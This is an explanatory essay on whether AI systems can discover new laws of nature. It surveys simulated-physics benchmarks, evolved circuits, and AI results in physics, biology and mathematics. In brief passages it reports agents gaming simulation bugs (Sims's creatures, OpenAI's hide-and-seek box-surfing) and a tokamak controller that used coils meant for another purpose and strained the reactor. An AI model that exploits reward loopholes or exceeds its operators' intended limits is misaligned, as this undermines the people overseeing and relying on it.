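Eleven models tried each world five times. Claude Opus 4.7, made by Anthropic, passed 26.4 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent on a single attempt and 36.4 per cent in five. No other model passed more than 9.1 per cent in five attempts. Such scores go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4, the version before GPT-5.5, passed less than 1 per cent on a single attempt.

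If all the worlds had been equally hard, Opus 4.7, with a pass rate of 26.4 per cent per attempt, should have passed about 78 per cent of them at least once in five attempts (1 − (1 − 0.264)⁵ ≈ 0.78). It passed only 50 per cent, and failed the rest on all five attempts.

The world called the oscillator gives a good idea of what a success involved. One particle sits still and acts on a second, which the model can place where it likes. If p₁ is the strength of the first particle, p₂ the inertia of the second, r the distance between them and t the time since the start, then the second particle accelerates towards the first at

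a = 0.8·(p₁/p₂)·cos(πt/2)/r.

The cosine is strange because it makes the force law change with time, unlike the known laws of gravity and electricity. The attraction fades to zero after one unit of time, becomes an equally strong repulsion after two, and returns to its original strength after four.

In one of its successful attempts, Opus 4.7 began by measuring over a wide range of positions and times. The particles' velocities rose and fell, so in the second round it measured for much longer to find out how often this happened. In the third it concluded that the force must depend on time, and requested that its proposed law be fitted to the data. The fit was good, so in the fourth round it submitted the law and passed.

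Another attempt by Opus 4.7 in the same world began similarly, but this time the model looked at how the particles behaved shortly after the start, guessed that the force was proportional to 1/r, and checked the guess by measuring even sooner after the start. The cosine falls by only 1.2 per cent in the first tenth of a time unit, so the measurements agreed with a force that was constant over time. The model submitted the wrong law in round five, with 11 rounds unused. It evidently knew enough to solve this world, but its success depended partly on luck in choosing when to measure.

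### Missing what cannot be seen

The worlds that even the best models failed to work out mostly contained something hidden. In the dark matter world, 20 visible particles and ten invisible ones pull on the test particles. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made ten attempts between them and never suggested that there might be unseen matter. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic close encounters. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 accounted for the discrepancy with an imaginary spring pulling everything towards the centre.

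Both models had the concept they needed, since their training data covered dark matter and Neptune, which Le Verrier found by taking much smaller discrepancies seriously. In another world, the particles belonged to three types with different strengths, and one type repelled instead of attracting. All ten attempts assumed a single strength. In two of them, Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the strengths differed, but then discarded the finding as an artefact of overfitting.

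Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues found the same weakness in eight scientific fields. According to Wiemann and colleagues, who cite the study, AI agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the records and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26 per cent. An agent that does this could explain away evidence of an undiscovered law in its own data.

A correct explanation matters less to an agent whose only goal is to use an effect. On the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues have made public, GPT-5.5's programs met the accuracy standard in 35 of 55 attempts and Opus 4.7's did so in 25, though Opus 4.7 more often explained correctly what it was predicting. GPT-5.5's formulas might still be enough to count as exploiting a law, as defined here, as long as conditions stayed close to those it had tested.

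The marks for explanation also deserve some caution. In one world, the open model Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law with a coefficient of about 0.16, which gave nearly perfect predictions. The judge gave it half marks because the marking scheme required a "fractional Laplacian", an unusual kind of derivative in the equation for the field. But in two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a coefficient of 1/(2π), or 0.159. If the simulation used that order, Qwen3.5 found the right law and lost marks for stating it in a simpler form.

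### Exploring without a task

In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. Röntgen had no such hint when a screen in his laboratory began to glow. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that leaves the hint out. The system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated glass room with some balls and boxes, and the prompt begins "Explore freely and report what you learn." The model can push, throw and hold things, or wait. It can also build apparatus from parts such as rods, hinges and springs.

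One of the 15 rooms has ordinary physics, and each of the others has a single altered law. In one room, an object of mass m falls with acceleration

a = g·√(m₀/m),

where m₀ is a reference mass, so a ball four times as heavy as another accelerates half as fast. In another, gravity strengthens and weakens by 30 per cent every six seconds. A discovery counts only if the report states the law correctly, including the conditions under which it applies, and if recorded experiments support everything the report claims. A language model does the marking.

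OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs in the altered rooms. The other 11 models made none. The published figures are consistent with three runs per room, which would mean Astra made seven discoveries in 42 runs.

The zeros partly reflect a strict standard. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7 per cent of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19.0 per cent, but none of Claude Opus 5's reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra's reports almost always passed that check but usually did not identify the full law. In a room where red balls attract one another, for instance, it established that the balls it had tested did so, but not how the attraction changes with distance or whether it applies to other red balls.

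Models also reported laws that did not exist. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1 per cent of all reports as false alarms or unsupported explanations. DeepSeek-Flash decided that a grey tile was slippery because a ball rolled further on it, but did not allow for the ball already moving when the model pushed it. GPT-6 Astra made no such mistakes in this room. False alarms also make it harder to exploit real effects, because an agent that sees new laws everywhere will waste most of its experiments.

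### How GPT-6 Astra found a force that kept disappearing

One of GPT-6 Astra's successes was in a room where a steady force drives the red ball north. The force switches off for ten seconds whenever the explorer pushes or throws anything, so the obvious way to investigate the ball, pushing it, stops the force the explorer needs to observe.

At first the red ball stopped after a push, and GPT-6 Astra inferred that no lasting force was acting on it. Later, while the model was holding the blue ball for a collision test, the red ball started to move with nothing touching it. GPT-6 Astra postponed the collision and measured how long the red ball took to restart. It then pushed the blue ball and found that this also reset the delay. The model worked out that any push or throw, on either ball, suspends the force for ten units of time. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart in the same room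 but carried on with its planned tests.

GPT-6 Astra also built a weighing platform in this room to compare the two balls. The red ball drifted off the flat pan, so the model added walls and got stable readings.

In another room, GPT-6 Astra tested two explanations for why a red ball and a blue ball exchanged colours when they collided. The balls may have swapped colours, or each may have flipped independently to the other colour. Either would produce the same result, so GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which should both turn blue if balls flip and stay red if they swap. The balls stayed red, which supported the swap explanation.

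Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra. When they told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose from 16.7 to 28.6 per cent. When they took away its ability to build apparatus, the rate fell to 4.8 per cent. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no useful difference, because the model stopped after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions still open.

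These percentages correspond to about 12, seven and two discoveries out of 42 runs. If the runs are independent and apparatus made no difference, a gap as large as that between seven and two would occur by chance about one time in six. Building instruments plausibly helps, but this experiment is too small to establish that. The evidence that GPT-6 Astra tends to stop early is stronger.

GPT-6 Astra made no complete discovery in three harder rooms with more complicated laws, which Yang and colleagues had a language model design. One room combined the interrupted force with a rule that makes a green ball copy the red ball's launch velocity 12 seconds later. GPT-6 Astra had discovered both laws when each was in a separate room. In the combined room, it recorded the red ball's drift and the green ball's odd movements but never identified the two timing rules.

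All the laws in these simulations are short rules that a person or a language model wrote, using familiar ingredients such as forces, distances and delays. A simulated experiment also costs almost nothing and takes no time to set up. Success in such a world is therefore only modest evidence that an AI system could find a new regularity in a ceramic or a cell, where there may be no short rule to find. But the simulations are harder than reality in one respect. Nothing else in the glass room suggests that pushing a blue ball should affect a red one, whereas real laws tend to be related, so known laws can help predict new effects. Josephson, for example, predicted his current between superconductors before anyone had measured it. An AI system that scores badly on arbitrary rules may therefore do better with real ones.

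### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, proposed a test that uses a real law. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes the test as training an AI system on everything people knew up to 1911 and checking whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports his view that a system that passes would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the full range of human mental abilities. According to El País, he expects a system to pass within the next decade.

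The choice of 1911 makes the task easier than it may seem. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Le Verrier's figures for Mercury and Riemann's geometry were also available. A system that passed would have completed a theory Einstein had already begun, which would still be an extraordinary achievement.

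*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that today's language models could not have discovered general relativity. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for what has been observed. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly prove the theorems of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of arriving at those assumptions. In his view, induction would not help, because in 1915 there were too few relevant observations to generalise from.

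This describes well what made Einstein's work unusual, but the claim that models are incapable of abduction looks too strong. GPT-6 Astra saw a ball move for no apparent reason, proposed an explanation that no earlier case had supplied, and designed an experiment to test it. That is abduction, although on a very small scale and with concepts the model already had. The altered-law tests do not show whether a model could invent a concept as new as curved spacetime.

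Several people have begun training models on old texts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on material written before 1900. According to 张, Hla described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without showing much grasp of the physics. Hla's prompts also helped it a good deal, since he knew which puzzles would turn out to matter.

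The largest of these models described so far is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) written before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model rates a second world war as unlikely and describes a 2026 in which steamships cross from London to New York in ten days. The developers measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. This measure rose sharply for events after 1930 and levelled off after the 1960s.

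Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is hard. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. The Decoder reports that talkie had picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations despite a filter meant to catch them. If a model like this did produce general relativity, sceptics would reasonably suspect that its training data had included the theory.

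One check for leaks of later text into the training data is to compare how well a model predicts writing from before and after its cut-off date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913, needs 1.24 bits to encode each byte of earlier writing and 1.60 for each byte of later writing. That is a rise of 30 per cent, as one would expect if the model has little information about what came afterwards. But the rise for talkie is 41 per cent, and that model still had some information about the United Nations. The check can reveal a large leak and miss a small one, and a single paragraph about Einstein would be enough to spoil a test of discovery.

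张 reported in September 2026 that these models were still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's. They are also much weaker than the best current models, for reasons unconnected with creativity. Meta trained its small model Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had, and far less text survives from before 1911 than from before 1931. Scanning errors weaken the models further. In the developers' experiments, ordinary scans of old pages gave only 30 per cent of the performance of hand-transcribed text. A failure by talkie is therefore very weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could have done in Einstein's place. *Introducing talkie* reported that the developers were already training a model on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

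Even if a machine rediscovered general relativity from what was known in 1911, there might be nothing comparable to find today. Astronomers' tables in 1911 already contained the evidence for a new theory of gravity. Carroll argues that nothing similar remains in the everyday regime, and the machine's success would not refute his argument.

### Circuits that used effects their designers had left out

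Physicists now use optimisation programs to design experiments, and such programs have found unfamiliar effects in work that was not set up to look for laws. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He had a program that imitates natural selection design it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire almost instantly.

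The program began with 50 random designs for a patch of ten by ten cells. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it the two tones, and scored it by how much its output voltage differed between them. It then combined the better designs with each other, made a few random changes, and repeated the process for about 5,000 generations. Each design was a string of 1,800 ones and zeros, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible designs. The program tried roughly 250,000 of them in two or three weeks. The final circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

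An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, or components that take time to charge, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, and the tones vary over periods roughly 100,000 times as long, so it was not obvious how the cells could measure the tones.

Thompson then froze cells to see which ones mattered. Fewer than 40 of the 100 did. A few of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the chip's power supply or through weak electromagnetic fields. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained parts of the circuit's behaviour but never all of it.

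This is probably the closest anyone has come in a laboratory to the air conditioner's blueprint. Digital engineers treat a cell as either on or off and ignore everything else. Anyone who followed those rules would have deleted the unconnected cells from the diagram and expected the circuit to keep working. In the earlier notation, if K is the rules of digital design, P(s works | K) was low even though the circuit worked. The missing facts F were details of how one piece of silicon behaves, all consistent with known physics. The circuit used an unforeseen effect, but it is not evidence of new fundamental laws or even of a new higher-level regularity.

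The effect was also hard to rely on. When Thompson moved the design to a different patch of the same chip, it worked less well until the program had evolved it for about another 100 generations. It worked properly only within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. The program had used the peculiarities of a single chip because nothing in the scoring discouraged it. When Thompson later scored each design on several chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, he obtained circuits that worked on all the chips.

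Layzell and Jon Bird, also at Sussex, described a stranger case in 2002. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, and let a similar program connect transistors through switches on a circuit board. One of the successful circuits turned out to be a radio receiver. It used the tracks on the board as an aerial, and picked up and amplified a signal from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

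The program had no information about radio waves or other computers. Bird and Layzell had thought of the experiment as just the transistors and the board, but the score depended on everything that could affect the output, so a list of the parts would not have been enough to predict the result. The result is less impressive as engineering, since the circuit would have stopped working if someone had switched the computers off.

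A simulation of the same board would never have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had no reason to include the computers on the next desk. In a simulation, an optimiser often finds a mistake in the program. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated swimming and walking creatures in the early 1990s, warned that they would find and exploit any error that gave them free energy, even a rounding error. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the physics of their world, as programmed, let an agent propel itself even when it was not standing on the floor.

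The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games to get that far, and Thompson's program needed about 250,000 trials. GPT-6 Astra, which could already run a controlled comparison, typically took about 40 turns in the glass room. Blind search is practical on a chip because each trial lasts about five seconds. If a trial took three months, as it might with a drug, 250,000 of them in a row would take more than 60,000 years.

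## What AI has discovered in physics, biology and mathematics

By December 2026, AI systems had made many discoveries, most of them in mathematics. Nearly all their findings about nature were higher-level regularities or unforeseen effects of known laws, and none was a new fundamental law.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 research problems with unpublished answers. A world expert would typically need about a day for each, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty much longer. One problem concerned the disturbances that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. Another required adapting a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took a co-author of the original about a day. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost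 of less than $3. Without web search it still got 46, apparently because it had memorised much of the literature.

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the organisers initially marked nearly 90 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's answers correct. When they showed it the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked and found subtle errors in their own work. One of them, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, now gives the model one of his old papers every day, and it has comments on nearly all of them.

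GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 50 problems, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. Finding an equation from data is closer to discovering a law than the other 49 tasks were, but one problem is weak evidence, and solving it required a rather loose reading of the question.

Models do much worse on problems that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 such problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, of which GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 14 per cent, or about 11. Four AI models judged the answers without correct solutions to compare them with, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

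The answers in TheoPhysEval all follow from theories that physicists already had, so they are at most unforeseen effects of those theories. Chandra and colleagues point out that before calculating, a physicist has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something calculable. In their experience, models that have to come up with new problems choose dull ones, and models that get stuck are poor at switching to an easier problem that is equally interesting. In October 2026 they wrote that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

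Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI, had made the bolder claim in February that AI had produced its first significant discovery in theoretical physics. He and three others, including Andrew Strominger of Harvard, were studying gluons, the particles that carry the force inside atomic nuclei. Physicists had generally assumed that a certain class of gluon interactions could not happen. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for cases in which they can, and a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger thought the physicists might have found the trick themselves the next day, or never. The formula is a good example of an unforeseen effect because it follows from a theory from the 1970s. It applies only under special mathematical conditions that no collider reproduces, so nobody could build anything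 with it.

Claude has done a much longer calculation in the same field. A physicist had publicly challenged AI companies to calculate how six particles scatter in a simpler theory related to that of gluons, to nine levels of correction. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the problem in one sentence and then mostly told it to keep going. The calculation cost between one and two thousand dollars, and a specialist, Lance Dixon, confirmed the result. Woit (2026), in *Some HEP-TH News*, notes that Claude seems to have used known methods throughout.

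### Experiments designed by programs

Physicists have used programs to design experiments for about ten years. Mario Krenn, now a professor at the University of Tübingen, began doing this as a student in Vienna, when his group could not find an arrangement of optical components that would show the quantum effect they wanted. He described the components mathematically and spent a few hours writing a program to search through combinations of them. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* reports that the program had found a working design by the next morning.

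The program, MELVIN, combined components at random and calculated the quantum state of the light that would come out. If the state matched the one Krenn had specified, MELVIN removed any component that made no difference and reported the design. It also kept useful combinations as building blocks for later searches.

In early 2016, MELVIN produced a solution so strange that Krenn first suspected a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. MELVIN had rediscovered a trick from 1991 that Krenn had not given it, in which the light paths from two crystals overlap so exactly that nobody can tell which crystal a photon came from. His group developed this into a new way of entangling photons, which means linking them so that their measured properties are correlated. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes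 the work in a collection of surprising AI behaviour, as an example of experiments that physicists first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed.

A review in *Nature*, *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), covers recent work. According to Techno-Science's summary of the review, *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments*, programs have designed particle detectors, antennas for detecting neutrinos, and gravitational-wave detectors. In several studies, the programs' designs equalled or beat those of specialists. Physicists have built some of these designs.

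These programs find their designs by simulating known physics, so they find at most unforeseen effects of it. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial supera a científicos en el diseño de experimentos* (2026) reports Krenn's view that a few fundamental equations are already enough to get very far. A more sensitive detector might still reveal a new fundamental law once built.

People also still decide what the programs may try. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that automated laboratories can choose their own experiments, but only from actions and measurements that people have specified in advance. Such a system could not have invented Cavendish's torsion balance, although it could have run it very efficiently.

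A program in control of a real machine may find options that its operators had ruled out. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers trained an AI controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor, in Switzerland. The controller held the plasma steady for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had not thought possible, partly by using magnetic coils installed for a different purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. The physics was ordinary. Human engineers would have avoided those coils because they knew the danger, but the controller had no information about it.

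### The forces in a dusty plasma

The best example of AI finding a regularity in real measurements comes from Emory University. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and Justin Burton studied tiny plastic spheres floating in a plasma, a gas in which electrons have come loose from their atoms. The spheres pick up negative charge and exert forces on one another. Similar mixtures of dust and plasma occur in Saturn's rings and in the machines that make computer chips.

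The researchers first needed to know exactly how the spheres moved. A thin sheet of laser light swept up and down through the chamber while a fast camera photographed whatever it lit up. They stacked the photographs to follow each sphere in three dimensions and see how it sped up and slowed down.

They then assumed that the acceleration of sphere i had three causes:

aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢvᵢ

Here fᵢⱼ is the effect of another sphere j, summed over all the others, eᵢ is the effect of gravity and the electric fields in the chamber, and the last term is the drag of the gas on a sphere moving at velocity vᵢ. A separate neural network represented each term. The physicists did not specify how the force between two spheres should vary with distance or size, or require it to be the same in both directions.

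The computer adjusted the networks until their sum matched the measured accelerations. The final sum accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Because each network represented one physical cause, the physicists could examine the force between two spheres on its own. As a check, they calculated the mass of each sphere in two independent ways, and the results agreed.

The forces that two spheres exert on each other turned out to be unequal. Charged atoms stream past the spheres and gather in the wake of each one. The wake attracts the next sphere downstream, but the downstream sphere repels the one upstream. Newton's rule that every force has an equal and opposite reaction still holds, because the streaming atoms carry away the difference in momentum. Physicists already expected some effect of this kind and could now measure it precisely.

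The relationship between a sphere's charge and its radius changes with the conditions in the plasma, although the standard assumption was that the two are proportional. The distance over which the force fades depends on the size of the sphere as well as on the plasma. Theorists had assumed that it depended only on the plasma.

These are new higher-level regularities that laboratory measurements support directly, but they are small corrections to a theory that specialists already used. Much of the success came from people's choice of equation. The model that learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's law had no such equation built in.

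### Mechanisms and patterns in biology

Since 2025, AI systems have correctly predicted several things in biology that nobody knew. One prediction concerned how the antibiotic enterololin works. Jon Stokes's group at McMaster University in Canada found the drug with help from MIT researchers. It kills *E. coli* and its relatives but leaves most other gut bacteria alone. The researchers gave enterololin's structure to DiffDock, an AI program that predicts how small molecules fit into proteins. DiffDock predicted that the drug attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that moves fatty proteins towards the cell's outer membrane.

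Stokes's group then grew bacteria with the drug until some became resistant. These had mutations in the genes for LolCDE, as expected if the drug acts there, and other tests supported this. Stokes estimated that the work took about six months and $60,000, when such work can take two years and cost far more. But biologists already knew of other drugs that block LolCDE, so DiffDock identified an unknown fact about one molecule rather than a new kind of mechanism.

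In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale found a previously unreported effect of the drug silmitasertib using C2S-Scale, a language model they had trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. They wanted a drug that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without this signal and selected silmitasertib. In laboratory-grown human cells of a type absent from the model's training data, silmitasertib had no effect by itself, but with a low dose of interferon, the cells displayed about 50 per cent more of the molecules that make them visible to the immune system.

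People easily miss an effect that appears only when two conditions coincide. With 4,000 drugs there are about eight million possible pairs, so no laboratory could test them all one at a time. This is a good reason to expect that many such effects remain undiscovered. But the test took place in a dish, not in patients.

A better-known case is weaker evidence of discovery than it first appeared. In early 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating language models, took two days to explain how certain genetic parasites spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already spent years establishing this but had not yet published it, so the work tested the system on a known answer and was not a new discovery. The system also had access to a paper the group published in 2023, which contained an important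 part of the answer.

Biologists have also used AI to make things that work without first finding out why. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect *E. coli* and are harmless to people. They made and tested about 300, and 16 worked. One contained a DNA-packing protein from a distantly related virus, and images showed the protein in an unusual position in the virus's shell. Evo had learned enough about which sequences go together to produce working viruses, but it did not produce a theory of why they work. This is exploiting a regularity in the sense used here. Only about one in 20 of the designs worked, so the researchers still had to test many of them.

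### Limits in mathematics that turned out to be false

AI has done far more to overturn expert opinion in mathematics and computer science. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods need fewer, but for all of them the worst case still grew exponentially. The hypothesis stated that this was unavoidable, so that every method would need at least about

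2^(cn) steps

for some fixed number c greater than zero.

OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the main idea on 16 October with no human input. Here o(n) means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as the puzzle grows. For a puzzle with 1,000 variables, a hypothetical method that needed 2^(n/log₂n) steps would have an exponent of about 100 instead of 1,000. The refutation concerns very large puzzles and does not by itself give engineers a faster program for the puzzles they solve today.

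Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for more than 20 years to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. Those arguments, and others based on a stronger version of the hypothesis, have now lost their support, though the problems may still be hard. P versus NP, the more famous question of whether problems like 3-SAT have a truly fast solution, is still open.

The other example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Phones, medical scanners and audio software all use it. Since 1965 the standard method for n measurements has taken about n log n steps, and nobody had found a method that grew more slowly. Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* how OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms on 6 October that needed very slightly fewer, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying large whole numbers. Most experts had believed that n log n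 was the best possible for multiplication. On 24 November OpenAI proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, the Fourier transform needs about

n√(log n) steps

and no fewer. For a million measurements, n log₂n is about 20 million and n√(log₂n) about 4.5 million, although these formulas leave out constant factors that could cancel the saving in practice.

Of the three meanings, these results are closest to an unforeseen effect, because the faster algorithms follow from rules that mathematicians already knew. None of the results concerns a law of nature. A computer scientist in 2025 who saw only a description of the 3-SAT algorithm and its running time would have assumed that it contained a mistake. They could have learned that it was correct by checking the proof, whereas the person with the air conditioner's blueprint had to learn some physics first.

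### What the false limits imply about nature

Experts believed in these limits largely because many clever people had looked for a better method and failed. Such failures partly reflect the searchers' abilities, so they become much weaker evidence when a more capable searcher arrives. Some beliefs about nature have no stronger support than this. Anyone who assumes that a superintelligence could not find a much better catalyst or battery, because chemists have looked for so long, should be less confident after October 2026.

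The lesson applies much less to Carroll's argument about everyday physics, because his limits on new forces come from measurements that a cleverer physicist would also have to accept.

Experts have not been wrong about mathematics in general. Nearly all mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to be true, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude in November 2026. Computer scientists had always treated the Exponential Time Hypothesis as unproven, and some had openly doubted the strong version for years.

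Physicists also confirm surprising results differently from mathematicians. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, but physicists have to make observations. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) illustrates this with general relativity. The theory explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted it to predict something that nobody had measured. In 1919, observations of a solar eclipse showed starlight bending by the amount Einstein had calculated.

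Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe our world. OpenAI faced this problem with a 1,147-page manuscript on the theories behind particle physics, part of which it announced as a rigorous proof that a completed version of the Standard Model exists. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit (2026) objects that the manuscript's theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks a Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. This objection would apply even if the proof were correct.

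### The quantum gravity preprint

On 25 November 2026, five days after Alpöge announced his proof, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. Chandrasekaran works at both Stanford University and OpenAI. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he worked with GPT-6 Astra for months and that the model processed about 400 million tokens, roughly the length of 3,000 books.

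Physicists usually start by treating gravity as small ripples on a fixed background of space and time, which produces infinite answers at very high energies. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts instead with a limited region called a causal diamond, which is enclosed between a flash of light spreading out from one event and another flash converging on a later event. He solves Einstein's equations on the surfaces that the light traces out, turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones, and joins diamonds together to cover larger regions.

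He reports a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual method gives an infinite one. He also recovers Einstein's equations at large scales, and a formula from the 1970s for the entropy S of a black hole, which measures how many hidden arrangements it could have:

S = A/4

Here A is the area of the black hole's surface in the smallest natural units of area. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, S is about 10⁷⁷. Any serious theory of quantum gravity should give this formula.

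Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London called the author a serious physicist but rejected the claim. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, argues that the paper obtains the entropy without counting the hidden arrangements, and that the proof of a key step assumes its own conclusion. The paper also takes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom instead of deriving it. Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this type of theory. They judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He had not checked all of their work. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim supports a rival theory.

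Woit dismissed the paper after little more than a glance because he had seen thousands of similar claims fail. But another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, thought it contained an amount of work that would once have taken years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly congratulated Chandrasekaran.

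Oppenheim's objections are specific enough for other physicists to check, but by early December they had not had time. Even if Chandrasekaran can answer them all, his theory covers only gravity in empty space and, according to Xataka, offers nothing measurable at present. It would be the first proposal for a new fundamental law in which an AI system did much of the work, but it would still be only a proposal, about energies far beyond the reach of any collider. So physicists outside the AI companies do not yet generally credit AI with a major discovery about nature.

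### Whether people can understand what AI finds

People can sometimes confirm an AI result long before they understand it. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof within a day, but a mathematician reading one line per second, without sleeping, would need over six months to finish it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had warned in July that AI could produce more true results than people can absorb or use, a problem he called "proof indigestion" (Marcus, *Two critical updates re*).

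Other results have been much easier to follow. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Lance Fortnow. An AI system's first solution may be needlessly complicated, in which case its length is a poor measure of how hard the underlying idea is.

Designs for experiments fall somewhere in between. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an improved gravitational-wave detector whose design nobody could explain. Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology, who worked on such designs with Krenn, has said that one of them looked like a mess at first. He would probably have rejected it if a student had proposed it. The design sent the light around an extra ring, kilometres long, before measuring it. His group needed months to work out that the ring reduced quantum noise. Russian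 physicists had published the underlying idea decades earlier, but nobody had pursued it in an experiment.

Adhikari's detector resembles the air conditioner's blueprint in that an expert saw the plan and did not expect it to work. However, he could evaluate it by simulation before he understood it. If a design relied on a regularity missing from people's simulations, they would have to build the device to find out whether it worked.

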